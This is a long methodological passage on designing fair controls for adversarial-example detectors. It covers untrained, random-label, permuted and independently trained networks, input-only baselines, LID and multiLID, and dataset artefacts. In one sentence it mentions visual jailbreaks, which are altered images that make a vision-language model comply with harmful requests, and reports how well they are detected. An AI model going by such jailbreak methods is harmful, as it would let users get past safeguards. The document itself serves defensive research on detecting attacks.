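A network trained on random labels gets the same images as the attacked model but cannot learn what distinguishes a panda from a gibbon. The experimenter shuffles the labels among the training images once, then trains the network to reproduce them. Adebayo and colleagues trained their network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of its training images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

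A network trained on random labels still learns something about images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then retrained it on 25,000 different images. In some settings it learned the new images faster than a network that started from scratch, even after they had scaled the weights back to their initial size. They traced part of this benefit to the first layer, where the main directions of variation among the weights come to match those among image patches. The same match appears with correct labels, because a small patch carries almost no information about the class of the whole image.

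Many attacks add energy in directions where clean images vary little. A network whose filters match the statistics of natural images may separate those directions from the rest without having learned any classes. If a network trained on random labels scores well above untrained networks and close to a normally trained one, the useful learned features probably concern image statistics. If it scores no better than untrained networks, it is more likely that the useful features relate to classes.

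Low detector scores are harder to interpret when they come from the late layers of a network trained on random labels. Maennel and colleagues found that later layers specialise to the random labels, which can leave many ReLUs inactive. A detector reading those layers might fail because they have lost information, or because the network never learned the true classes. Detectors that read several depths help to separate these two explanations.

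The networks being compared also need similar training. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), a study of how weights change during training, describes a suitable design. Every condition starts from the same initialisation and uses the same image order. The design shuffles labels across images while keeping the number of examples in each class unchanged. One condition reshuffles the labels in every pass through the data, so the network has no fixed labels to memorise.

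Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of images) because it provides weak supervision by teaching the network that altered copies of an image belong together. If the attacked model was trained with augmentation and the random-label network was not, the two networks differ in more than their labels. The simplest remedy is to train another network with the correct labels and otherwise the same procedure as the random-label one.

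### Independently trained networks

An untrained control cannot test the attacked-model claim. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the attacked model and 0.80 on untrained networks. The gap suggests that training helped, but the detector might have reached 0.95 on any network trained on these images. If it scores 0.93 on an independently trained network, then 0.13 of the 0.15 gap comes from features that training tends to produce, and at most 0.02 is specific to the attacked model.

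Two papers give good reason to expect a high score from such a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. These patterns are in the data, so separate classifiers tend to learn similar ones, which would explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool networks they were not made for. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If both arguments are right, a perturbation made for one network should disturb many ordinary learned features in another.

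Transfer also complicates the comparison, because if most of the adversarial images also fool the independent network, it is in effect a second attacked model. Equal scores would then not show whether the detector works on a network that the attack failed to fool. The experimenter should therefore report how often the images fool each independent network, and calculate the detection score separately for the images that fool it and those that do not. A high score on the images that do not fool it would show that the detector can work even when the network supplying its features classifies the image correctly.

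Some networks are also simply better sources of features than others. A crossed design can separate this from a true attacked-model effect. The experimenter trains networks A and B, makes adversarial images for each, and runs the detector on all four combinations. Here is an example with invented AUROC values:

| Adversarial images made for | Features from A | Features from B |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.96 | 0.92 |
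| Network B | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Across the two attacks, the detector averages 0.945 when it uses the attacked network's features and 0.930 when it uses the other network's, an advantage of 0.015. The attack on A alone gives a difference of 0.04, but this overstates the advantage because A's features also do better on the images made for B. With more than two networks, the same calculation also shows how much the advantage varies.

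The networks need to be trained separately from the start. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share most of what that model learned, so similar scores from them are weak evidence that separately trained networks would also score similarly. The networks should also have similar accuracy on clean images, since one could score worse just because it was poorly trained. If training large models again is too expensive, researchers can look for published models that differ only in their random seed, or state that they left the attacked-model claim untested.

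### Permuting the hidden units

The last control leaves the network's function unchanged. In a layer h = ReLU(Wx + b), the experimenter reorders the units with a permutation matrix P. The rows of W and the entries of b move in the new order, and so do the columns of the next layer's weight matrix U:

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, U′ = UPᵀ

The new activations are h′ = Ph. Since PᵀP is the identity, U′h′ = UPᵀPh = Uh, so the next layer receives the same input as before. *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing* (2022) gives an example with three hidden units, whose activations are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and a unit in the next layer with weights 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.98, and it stays the same when the first two hidden units and their weights are swapped.

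A refitted readout should give the same detection score too. A linear readout with coefficients a can use the permuted coefficients Pa, and the usual penalties on coefficient size do not change. Mahalanobis distances, cosine similarities and nearest-neighbour distances do not depend on the order of the features. A readout that starts from random weights, such as a small neural network, may give a slightly different score, but the difference should be no larger than between two fits to the original features.

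In a convolutional network, the experimenter permutes whole channels but not the positions within them. The settings of any normalisation layer must move with their channels, and layers joined by a skip connection need the same permutation. These details are easy to get wrong, so the first step is to check that the network's output is unchanged. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, required the outputs of small networks to change by less than 10⁻⁵ on 4,096 random inputs.

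If the outputs agree but the detection score changes noticeably, the code has a fault or the fit is unstable. For example, the program may have reused activations saved from the original network, or the readout may still select units by their old positions. Another check is to run the permuted network once with the old readout. The score will usually drop, which confirms that the program is using the new activations.

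An unchanged score gives no information about what the network learned. For example, in a different setting, Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small game-playing networks as text and asked it to name the game. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts with the original networks and 6 of 8 with permuted copies. Kundu concluded that the control was almost trivial, because Claude examined the rows and columns of the weight matrices one at a time and permutation leaves the values in each unchanged. Kundu suggests stronger controls, including retraining the network from a different seed.

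### Objections to the original tests

Several later papers disputed the conclusions about saliency maps, and some of their objections also apply to detectors. One of the earliest concerned how similarity was measured. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an early version of Adebayo and colleagues' work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They argued that its result for integrated gradients came from two choices in the analysis. Integrated gradients gives black pixels a value of exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so these shared zeros alone produced a high correlation. The analysis also ignored signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between maps from trained and random networks fell to zero.

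The objection about black pixels matters little for an untrained control for detectors, because this control should reveal structure that comes from the input, even though that structure was a nuisance when comparing maps. The point about signs also applies to detectors. A detector that uses only the size of activations, or their average over a whole layer, may discard the information that distinguishes trained features from random ones. A small gap between the trained and untrained networks is then evidence about that readout, not about the network in general.

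Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that methods which multiply by the input carry its structure into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text. Similarly, a detector that combines activations with the raw input may score well on any network, trained or not, and a result for image classifiers may not hold for language models.

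Noise is a more serious concern. Binder and colleagues proved that random, uninformative maps achieve nearly the best possible result on one common similarity measure, because two unrelated noise patterns have nothing in common. A method can therefore pass the test by being noisy. For detectors, a control network whose activations are almost constant or full of noise will score poorly, which inflates the trained network's advantage. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a randomised ResNet-50 whose output no longer changed when parts of the image were hidden. Its normalisation layers had kept their trained values while the other weights were random. A low control score counts as evidence only if the network still responds to its inputs, so the initialisation and normalisation settings need care.

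Binder and colleagues also argue that the test should show only whether randomisation has an effect, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Similar caution applies to detectors, because the gap between a detector's AUROC on trained and untrained networks measures what training contributed, not how good the detector is. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on the trained network and 0.98 on untrained ones has a tiny gap, but it detects attacks far better than one that scores 0.80 and 0.55.

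Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results depend on the task. In a picture of only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, but so may a map of a random network that responds to the strokes. The two maps can therefore agree even when the method is sound. To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was different from its most visible part. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

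The objection that results depend on the task applies strongly to detectors. A large perturbation may be so obvious that detectors built on trained and untrained networks both score close to 1, which leaves no room for a gap between them. The same detector could depend on learned features when the perturbation is smaller or its statistics resemble those of clean images. An experiment should therefore include several attacks and perturbation sizes, some of them hard to detect from the pixels alone. The control is still valid, but each result applies only to the attacks and data tested.

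### A minimum set

Testing the learned-feature claim requires at least several freshly initialised networks and one permuted copy of the attacked model. The permuted copy should come first because it takes almost no work and can reveal mistakes in the code that would affect every later comparison. Several fresh networks are needed because random networks of the same design can respond quite differently to the same perturbation.

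The attacked-model claim also requires at least two independently trained networks, preferably in a crossed design. With only one, researchers cannot tell how much the score varies between ordinary training runs. A paper claiming that its detector relies on class information the network has learned should also include a random-label network.

Shuffled and partly randomised networks can wait until there is a gap to explain. If the budget allows only one more kind of control beyond the fresh networks and the permuted copy, independently trained networks are the best choice. Many descriptions of these detectors refer to the model under attack, and no other control in the table tests whether that particular model matters.

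## Running the untrained control fairly

An untrained control is fair if the two detectors differ only in the weights of the network that supplies their features. The images, tuning effort and numerical settings can easily differ too, and any of these differences can create or hide a gap between the trained and untrained results. No published study appears to have run the same detector on trained and untrained networks with real adversarial examples. In the closest comparison, which used AI-generated images, detection was perfect on both networks with one readout and mixed with another.

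### The procedure in order

1. Split the clean images into training, validation and test sets before attacking them. Keep every altered copy of an image in the same set as its original.
2. Make the adversarial examples once, against the trained model. Save them in the same format as the clean images, then check how many of the saved files still fool the model.
3. Feed the same files to every network, with the same resizing and pixel scaling, and record activations at the same candidate layers.
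4. Refit the readout for each network, searching the same range of settings on the same validation images.
5. Choose the layers for each network by their scores on the validation images.
6. Score the test images once, with everything else fixed.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on several untrained networks with different random seeds. A new seed needs no training, only another pass of the images through a network.

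In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) handled their data in a similar order, though only for trained networks. They discarded images that the network misclassified, split the rest into 80 percent for training the detector and 20 percent for testing it, and made the altered copies within each part.

Keeping each image and its attacked copy in the same split matters most for the untrained network, because the two stay close together in random features. If the original is in the training set and the attacked copy is in the test set, a readout that relies on nearby examples will tend to label the copy clean, and the control's AUROC may fall below 0.5. In the late layers of a trained network, the two can lie far apart, so separating them does less harm there and produces a false gap between the trained network and the control.

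Settings that suit one network may not suit another. Ma and colleagues also tested a kernel density score, whose bandwidth sets how near another image must be to count as a neighbour. The best bandwidths for their networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and street numbers were 3.79, 0.26 and 1.0. With a Gaussian kernel, an image one bandwidth away contributes exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. If another network's activations are ten times larger and the experimenter keeps the old bandwidth, the same image is ten bandwidths away and contributes exp(−50). The score then depends almost entirely on the nearest image, or rounds to zero.

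The choice of layers can matter even more. In the doctoral thesis *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz tested a detector that uses the Fourier spectrum of a network's activations, meaning how strongly they vary at each spatial frequency. When Lorenz reused layers chosen for a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier on a copy trained to resist attacks, the detector's AUROC against FGSM was 0.75. Choosing a new layer for the copy raised the AUROC to 0.94.

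In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) raised the AUROC of a local intrinsic dimensionality detector against PGD from 0.74 to 0.93 by changing which layers it used in a single network. Tuning layers only on the trained network could therefore give it an advantage of nearly 0.2 over the untrained control that has nothing to do with what it learned.

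Choosing layers on the test set causes a different error. Suppose a network has 26 layers, all of them useless for detection, and each layer's AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.02. The best of the 26 will still score about 0.54 on average.

If the original detector reads fixed layers, the control's score at those layers is also worth reporting, because it shows whether training improved those particular features. Comparing the detector with a retuned control tests whether a good detector of this type needs a trained network at all.

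### Why the control keeps the attacked model's adversarial examples

Attacking the random network as well changes the images along with the features, although it may seem fairer because each detector then faces attacks on its own network. The new perturbation follows the random network's gradient, so it can leave a different pattern in the pixels. If the score changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether the pattern or the network caused it.

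Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the trained model under attack. On an untrained network, its AUROC is 0.94 with the same adversarial images and 0.60 with adversarial images made for the untrained network. The gap with the same images is only 0.01, so training contributed almost nothing to detecting these attacks. Someone who tested the untrained network only with images made for it would conclude that training contributed 0.35.

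Attacking a random network is also different from attacking a trained one. With ten classes, a random network classifies about one image in ten correctly, so for most images the attacker has no correct answer to overturn. The learned-feature claim is about detecting images that fool the trained model, so it can only be tested on those images. The attacker can still change the random network's output, but whether attacks on networks in general can be detected from the attacked network's own features is a separate, reasonable question.

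### Faults that distort the control

Most mistakes in running the untrained control make it too weak, which inflates the gap between the trained and untrained networks. Mistakes in handling the images tend to make the control too strong, because detectors built on either network can then pick up something other than the attack.

| Fault | Usual effect on the control | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
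| Activations explode or vanish | Too weak | Infinite, missing or all-zero values, or activations whose size changes greatly with depth |
| Batch-normalisation statistics left at defaults | Usually too weak | Stored means are all 0 and stored variances all 1 |
| Unscaled features | Too weak | The score jumps after standardising the features or loosening the readout's penalty |
| Readout tuned only on the trained network | Too weak | The score jumps after retuning |
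| Clean and adversarial images saved differently | Too strong | The detector flags unattacked images saved in the same way as adversarial ones |
| Clean and adversarial images in separate batches | Either | Scores change when the same images are in mixed batches |

The size of activations in a random network depends on the initialisation. If fully connected ReLU layers have n inputs each and random weights of variance c/n, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by c/2. He initialisation sets c = 2, which keeps the size constant. Over 20 layers, activations shrink to about a thousandth with c = 1 and grow about a thousandfold with c = 4.

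Very large activations can exceed 65,504, the largest number in standard 16-bit arithmetic, especially when squared to compute distances. Very small ones cause trouble when code adds a constant for numerical safety. For example, one routine in *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), the code behind Ma and colleagues' detector, adds 10⁻⁹ to squared distances before taking the square root. If the squared distances are much smaller than that, every neighbour appears equally far away. He initialisation and 32-bit arithmetic prevent most of these problems, and printing the average activation at each layer will reveal the rest.

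**Batch normalisation.** During training, a batch-normalisation layer keeps running averages of each channel's mean and variance, which it then uses at test time. In an untrained network these are usually still at their defaults, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the layer does almost nothing. Ma's code reads activations in test mode, so an untrained network with batch normalisation would have almost no normalisation unless the experimenter corrected this. In a network with skip connections, each block adds its output to its input. If the two have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the variance doubles at each block and is 256 times as large after the eight blocks of ResNet-18.

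To fix this, the experimenter runs clean training images through the untrained network in training mode without updating its weights. By default, each new batch makes up a fraction of 0.1 of PyTorch's updated running averages, so the starting values account for less than 1 percent after 44 batches. Keras uses 0.01 by default and needs 459 batches to reach the same point. The experimenter then switches the network to test mode and keeps the averages fixed.

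Some versions of ResNet also start the last normalisation scale in each block at zero, so an untrained block adds nothing to its input. The control then has far fewer working layers than the trained network. Setting those scales to 1 makes the comparison fairer.

Recording activations with the network in training mode is unreliable because each image's features then depend on the other images in its batch. If one batch is all clean and another all adversarial, normalisation subtracts each batch's own average, which can remove a real difference between them. It can also give all the images in a batch a shared feature that identifies the batch. Test mode with corrected statistics avoids both problems.

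If the untrained network's activations are 100 times smaller than the trained network's, a linear readout needs coefficients 100 times larger to give the same score, which makes a penalty on squared coefficients 10,000 times larger. The penalty will then keep the fitted coefficients too small to use the signal. To prevent this, the experimenter subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, calculating both on the training set separately for each network. Clean and adversarial images must be standardised with the same mean and standard deviation, because standardising them separately would erase any difference between their averages.

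Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, but an attack can produce values between them. Ma's code uses an FGSM step of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, where colour values span a range of 1. That step equals 12.75 levels, so nearly every changed value falls between two levels, where no clean value lies. A rule that looks for such values would catch these images without any network.

Rounding adversarial images to whole levels removes this clue, but it can also remove the attack. Rounding erases any change of less than half a level, while larger perturbations mostly remain. To match the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation, Ma used noise with a standard deviation of 0.007 on CIFAR-10, or about 1.8 levels, compared with a typical rounding error of 0.3. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper mention such rounding in a footnote to their finding that one readout succeeded at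 every perturbation size they tried.

Two quick tests can reveal faults that these checks miss. In the first, the experimenter adds a plainly visible pattern to half of the clean images and runs the full pipeline on the untrained network. If the AUROC is not close to 1, a low score on real attacks means little. In the second, the experimenter splits clean images at random into two groups and saves and batches one group exactly like the adversarial images, but without attacking it. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A higher score means the detector is responding to how the files were handled.

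### LID and multiLID

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes intrinsic dimensionality as the minimum number of latent variables that can describe the data. The volume of a ball in m dimensions grows as the m-th power of its radius, so the number of neighbours around a point should grow in the same way if the data fill those dimensions evenly. LID estimates m from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

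LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ(x)/r_k(x))]⁻¹

Here rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. With four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the logarithms add up to −1.155, their average is −0.289, and the LID is 3.46. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the LID unchanged, because the formula uses only ratios of distances.

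Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a higher LID than clean ones. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image off the lower-dimensional surface where clean images lie, and its neighbours then spread over more dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they computed one LID value per layer from an image's 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images, then fitted a logistic regression to these values. The AUROC was 0.82 for FGSM and 0.99 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

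The multiLID detector, which Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper introduced in their 2022 paper, keeps the terms separate instead of averaging them:

multiLID(x)[i] = −ln(rᵢ(x)/r_k(x)), for i = 1, …, k

The four distances above give 0.693, 0.357, 0.105 and 0. The last value is always zero, so each layer supplies k − 1 useful numbers. Distances of 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 and 1 have almost the same LID, but they give 0.386 three times and then 0. MultiLID can therefore separate two neighbourhoods that LID cannot.

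On trained networks, multiLID reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all six attacks and all five combinations of network and data set in the main experiments. It used new layers and a random forest, a readout that combines the votes of many decision trees. Lorenz and colleagues note that they tested each attack separately with constant settings, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

A rough calculation suggests that plain LID should be weak on an untrained network. Suppose the true LID is 15, k is 20, and the attack moves an image at right angles to the differences between images, by a tenth of the distance to the farthest neighbour. Every distance grows slightly, the ratios between them move closer to 1, and the estimated LID rises by about 1 percent. The standard error of the estimate is LID/√k, or about 22 percent of the LID. A single layer would then have an AUROC of about 0.51, and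 a perturbation twice as long would raise it only to about 0.56. Combining layers or using multiLID could improve on this, but a perfect score from a random network would be surprising enough to warrant a check for artefacts.

Such an artefact could come from the clean original of an adversarial image. Ma's code includes these originals in the reference batch and always drops the nearest neighbour, which is the image itself for a clean image and usually the original for an adversarial one. If a programmer dropped the nearest neighbour only for clean images, the adversarial image would keep its original as an unusually close neighbour. An original at a tenth of the distance to the farthest neighbour would cut an LID of 15 to below 6.

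If the reference images include the clean originals of the images under test, even a random network would separate clean from adversarial images almost perfectly. A deployed detector would not have those originals, so the safest design takes reference images from a separate set that excludes them.

### The comparison on generated images

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023), in *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used multiLID for a different task, distinguishing real images from those made by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They first tried multiLID directly on the pixels, with unsatisfactory results, then applied it to the activations of an untrained ResNet-18.

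The detector reads eight layers and uses ten neighbours in each, which gives 80 numbers per image. In most experiments, the researchers trained a random forest on these numbers with 1,600 images per class. They also ran a small comparison with a trained ResNet-18 and added logistic regression as a second readout. The accuracies were as follows, with 0.5 expected by chance:

| Real images | Generator | Readout | Untrained network | Trained network |
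|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | Random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet | DiT | Random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | DiT | Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The random forest results show that this task does not require a trained network, at least with this readout. But both networks perform at the ceiling, so the comparison cannot show whether one provides a stronger signal. With logistic regression, which leaves room for a difference, the trained network does ten points better on CIFAR-10 and two points worse on ImageNet.

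With 1,600 test images, the number used in the paper's sample-size experiment, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone, so the ImageNet difference could easily be chance. The CIFAR-10 difference is much larger, but the table gives only one figure per network type and doesn't show how results vary across random seeds, so an unusual random network might explain part of it.

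Lorenz and colleagues also contradict themselves about CIFAR-10. In the appendix, they write that the untrained features gave slightly higher accuracy, but their table shows higher accuracy for the trained features with logistic regression and a tie with the random forest. They may have described the result wrongly or swapped the columns, so it is unclear which features did better in the only comparison with a large difference.

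Other experiments in the same paper suggest how to keep accuracy below the ceiling. When the researchers trained the detector on unaltered images and tested it on blurred and JPEG-compressed ones, its accuracy fell from 1.0 to between 0.51 and 0.71, depending on the data set. Training on similarly altered images restored it to 1.0. Detectors trained on one generator also did poorly on others. These experiments used only the untrained network, but running the trained one under the same conditions would have left room for a difference between the two to show.

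The detector's sensitivity to blur and compression also makes it unclear what the detector was responding to. Real and generated images can differ in how they were processed as well as in what they show. The researchers cropped real bedroom photographs to 256 by 256 pixels to match the generated ones. Cropping does not change the remaining pixels, but the photographs may still carry traces of the camera and earlier compression. A detector that used such traces could work equally well on trained and untrained features, though the experiments do not show that this one used them.

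Even if late layers contribute most to a detector, that is not enough to show that the detector depends on training. In the 2022 multiLID experiments on adversarial examples, the last layers of a trained network contributed most to the random forest, but in the 2023 experiments the last layer was also the most important in an untrained ResNet-18.

Generated images are not adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by slightly changing existing images. A generator produces every pixel, so its images can differ from real ones in many ways. There is also no attacked model, so the comparison cannot test whether a particular network's features matter. It does show that a method designed for adversarial examples can detect manipulated or synthetic images very accurately using random layers.

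### What is missing for adversarial examples

Lorenz's thesis comes close to the missing comparison. It compares the Fourier spectra of a trained network's features with those of the raw pixels, but doesn't include an untrained network. On the classifier trained to resist attacks, a random forest detected FGSM with an AUROC of 0.99 from pixels and 0.91 from activations, even after Lorenz had chosen a better layer for the activations. With logistic regression, activations did better than pixels against the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 0.71 compared with 0.59. A trained network's advantage may therefore depend on both the attack and the readout.

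Ma and colleagues' results by layer also suggest that training could matter for some attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, LID did no better than chance in the early, convolutional layers, but it separated adversarial images from the others from the fully connected layers onward, most clearly at the final output. An untrained network might do badly here, since its final output has no connection to the classes. But the chance-level results came from early trained layers, which differ from late untrained ones in both depth and training, so only a direct test can show whether it would.

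A good starting point would be the 2022 multiLID experiment. Researchers could keep its adversarial images, replace each trained network with several untrained ones, and use reference images that exclude the originals. A score well below 1 on the untrained networks would be strong evidence that training contributed. If the untrained networks also scored 1, researchers could look for a difference at smaller perturbations, because Lorenz and colleagues found that logistic regression did worse as the perturbation shrank.

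## Controls on the inputs and the labels

If an untrained network detects adversarial images well, the signal does not depend on training, but its source is still unknown. The attack may leave a detectable pattern in the pixels, the data set may have an unusual property that any change to the images disrupts, or the readout may be flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the inputs or the labels without changing the networks.

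### Input-only baselines

An input-only baseline detects adversarial examples from the image or simple statistics of it, without activations from the attacked model or any control network. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe its frequency spectrum, such as the share of energy in low, middle and high frequencies. Another 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, including a 36-bin histogram of the directions of change. Two more measure edges and texture, and the last measures the image's distance from a reference set of clean images.

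They trained three small classifiers on these numbers: a support vector machine (SVM), a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees. The table gives their percentage accuracy when trained and tested on the same attack. Chance is 50 percent.

| Attack | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost | Detector based on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.80 | 99.60 | 99.75 | 98.73 |
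| PGD | 98.10 | 99.40 | 99.85 | 98.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.40 | 99.50 | 99.70 | 98.42 |
| DAmageNet | 98.16 | 99.62 | 99.50 | 98.12 |

DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Yang and colleagues write that they reserved it for testing, but they also report results for detectors trained on it, so the DAmageNet row deserves less weight.

The last column shows a feature-based detector, run for comparison, that groups images by the ReLUs they activate in a network. It reached 98 percent accuracy, but the neural network and XGBoost did better on every attack without using those activations. High accuracy on these attacks is therefore not evidence that a detector needs features from a network, whether trained or untrained.

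Classifiers using the image statistics also detected attacks that were not used in training. In these tests, XGBoost averaged 95.2 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. The lowest accuracy for any combination was 86.2 percent, for the neural network, with an AUROC of 0.992. Its scores still ranked adversarial images above clean ones almost perfectly, so most of the errors came from a threshold that suited only the training attack.

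Visual jailbreaks, which alter an image so that a vision-language model will comply with a harmful request, were harder to detect. Detection accuracy was 86.8 percent when the attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, and 98.2 percent when it had no limit. With about 200 test images at each level, the first figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Small perturbations, such as those within the 16/255 limit, leave more room for a trained network to do better.

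Yang and colleagues also give a proof that their statistics make clean and adversarial images linearly separable. The proof places a plane halfway between one image and its attacked copy, which is possible for any two distinct points. A detector needs a single boundary for all images and doesn't have the clean copy to compare against, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

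Detecting attacks from the image alone is a much older idea. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a simple classifier on images and separated adversarial from clean ones with over 99 percent accuracy, though they found limits to how well it generalised. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) later listed this detector's score against FGSM on CIFAR-10 as 1 at a perturbation size of 16/255 and 0.003 at 4/255. The table labels these scores AUC, but an AUC of 0.003 would mean that the detector ranked nearly every pair of clean and adversarial images the wrong way round. The 0.003 is more likely a detection rate, in which case the detector missed almost all the smaller perturbations.

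Moitra and colleagues built a detector that uses no information about the attacked model. It is a network of three convolutional layers with only 5,900 parameters. Its score, which they call energy, is the average size of the activations in the last layer. They trained it one layer at a time to give clean images low energy and adversarial images high energy. These adversarial images came from PGD attacks on a ResNet-18, while the protected classifier was a VGG19. Although the detector is a network, it counts as input-only because it learned the detection task from pixels.

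On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.98 for FGSM, 0.97 for PGD at 4/255, 0.79 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.5 for the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Moitra and colleagues class it as decision-based, meaning it works from the model's decisions.

These AUC values vary with the detector's threshold, which a true AUROC would not, so they probably summarise yes-or-no decisions. The error rates are easier to interpret. FAB images made for the VGG19 fooled it 99 percent of the time, and adding the detector lowered this only to 92 percent. The detector caught about 7 percent of the successful attacks, hardly more than its false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

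Moitra and colleagues explain that FAB changes the image too little to alter the energy much. Their results for Gaussian noise, which they count as an attack, support this explanation because the detector's AUC was 0.98, as high as for FGSM. The detector seems to measure how disturbed an image is, whether or not anyone designed the disturbance to fool a model.

Minimal attacks such as FAB are therefore a good test of the learned-feature claim. If a detector can identify them from a trained network's features but not from pixels or an untrained network's features, the trained features probably contain information beyond the size of the perturbation. But the input-only detector should be trained on FAB images before its failure counts as evidence. Moitra and colleagues trained theirs only on PGD images, so it may have missed a signal it could have learned from FAB images.

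Poor performance by one input-only baseline is weak evidence that the inputs lack the signal. In the experiments on generated images, multiLID did poorly on raw pixels but perfectly on untrained features computed from them. At least two baselines are therefore worth running, such as a tree-based classifier on image statistics and a small network trained on pixels, with the same images and tuning effort as the main detector. If the untrained network still does better than both, its architecture probably makes the signal easier to detect.

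### Oddities of the data set

The best-known example of a misleading data set in this field is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial images with principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial images contained more of the last patterns, which hardly vary in clean images.

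Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They averaged the absolute weight of each of the 784 components over clean images and over adversarial ones. The averages were the same for the first components but very different for the last ones. The last 74 components accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images because they consisted mostly of border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero, and a typical attack makes them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no empty border.

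If clean images have a border of zeros and the attack alters it, an untrained network would easily pick up the change. A convolutional filter without a bias outputs exactly zero on an all-zero patch, whatever its weights, so almost any nonzero activation at the border would reveal the alteration. The experimenter can test for this artefact by setting the border to zero in every image, clean and adversarial, and running the detector again. More generally, it helps to look for pixels or frequencies that hardly vary across clean images, and to repeat the experiment on a second data set.

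Another check is to test the detector on clean data from a new source. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained on simulated physics events, both clean and adversarial, and tested on real measurements. At strict thresholds, it still accepted around 80 percent of clean events, but it flagged some of the real ones as adversarial. If a detector flags many more clean inputs from a new source than from its training source, it may have learned what is typical of its training data instead of what attacks do.

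How researchers select examples can also reveal the label. If the adversarial set contains only successful attacks while the clean set contains all kinds of images, the two sets also differ in content, because some images are easier to attack than others. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) largely avoids this problem. It splits the successful attacks into two halves and takes the adversarial texts from one half and the clean originals from the other, so it never includes both versions of a text. When there are too few clean texts, it adds originals from failed attacks, which reintroduces a little of the difference. It also removes leftover formatting marks, such as line-break tags, from some of the data sets so that the model cannot use them to tell the sources apart.

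### Matched noise

Matched noise is random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, added to clean images. It tests whether a detector responds specifically to attacks or to any disturbance. Attacks that failed to fool the model provide a second comparison, as the table shows.

| Images | Disturbed as much as an attacked image | Perturbation computed from the attacked model | Fool the attacked model |
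|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | No |
| With matched noise | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Failed attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successful attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row adds one property to the row above it, so comparing neighbouring rows isolates that property.

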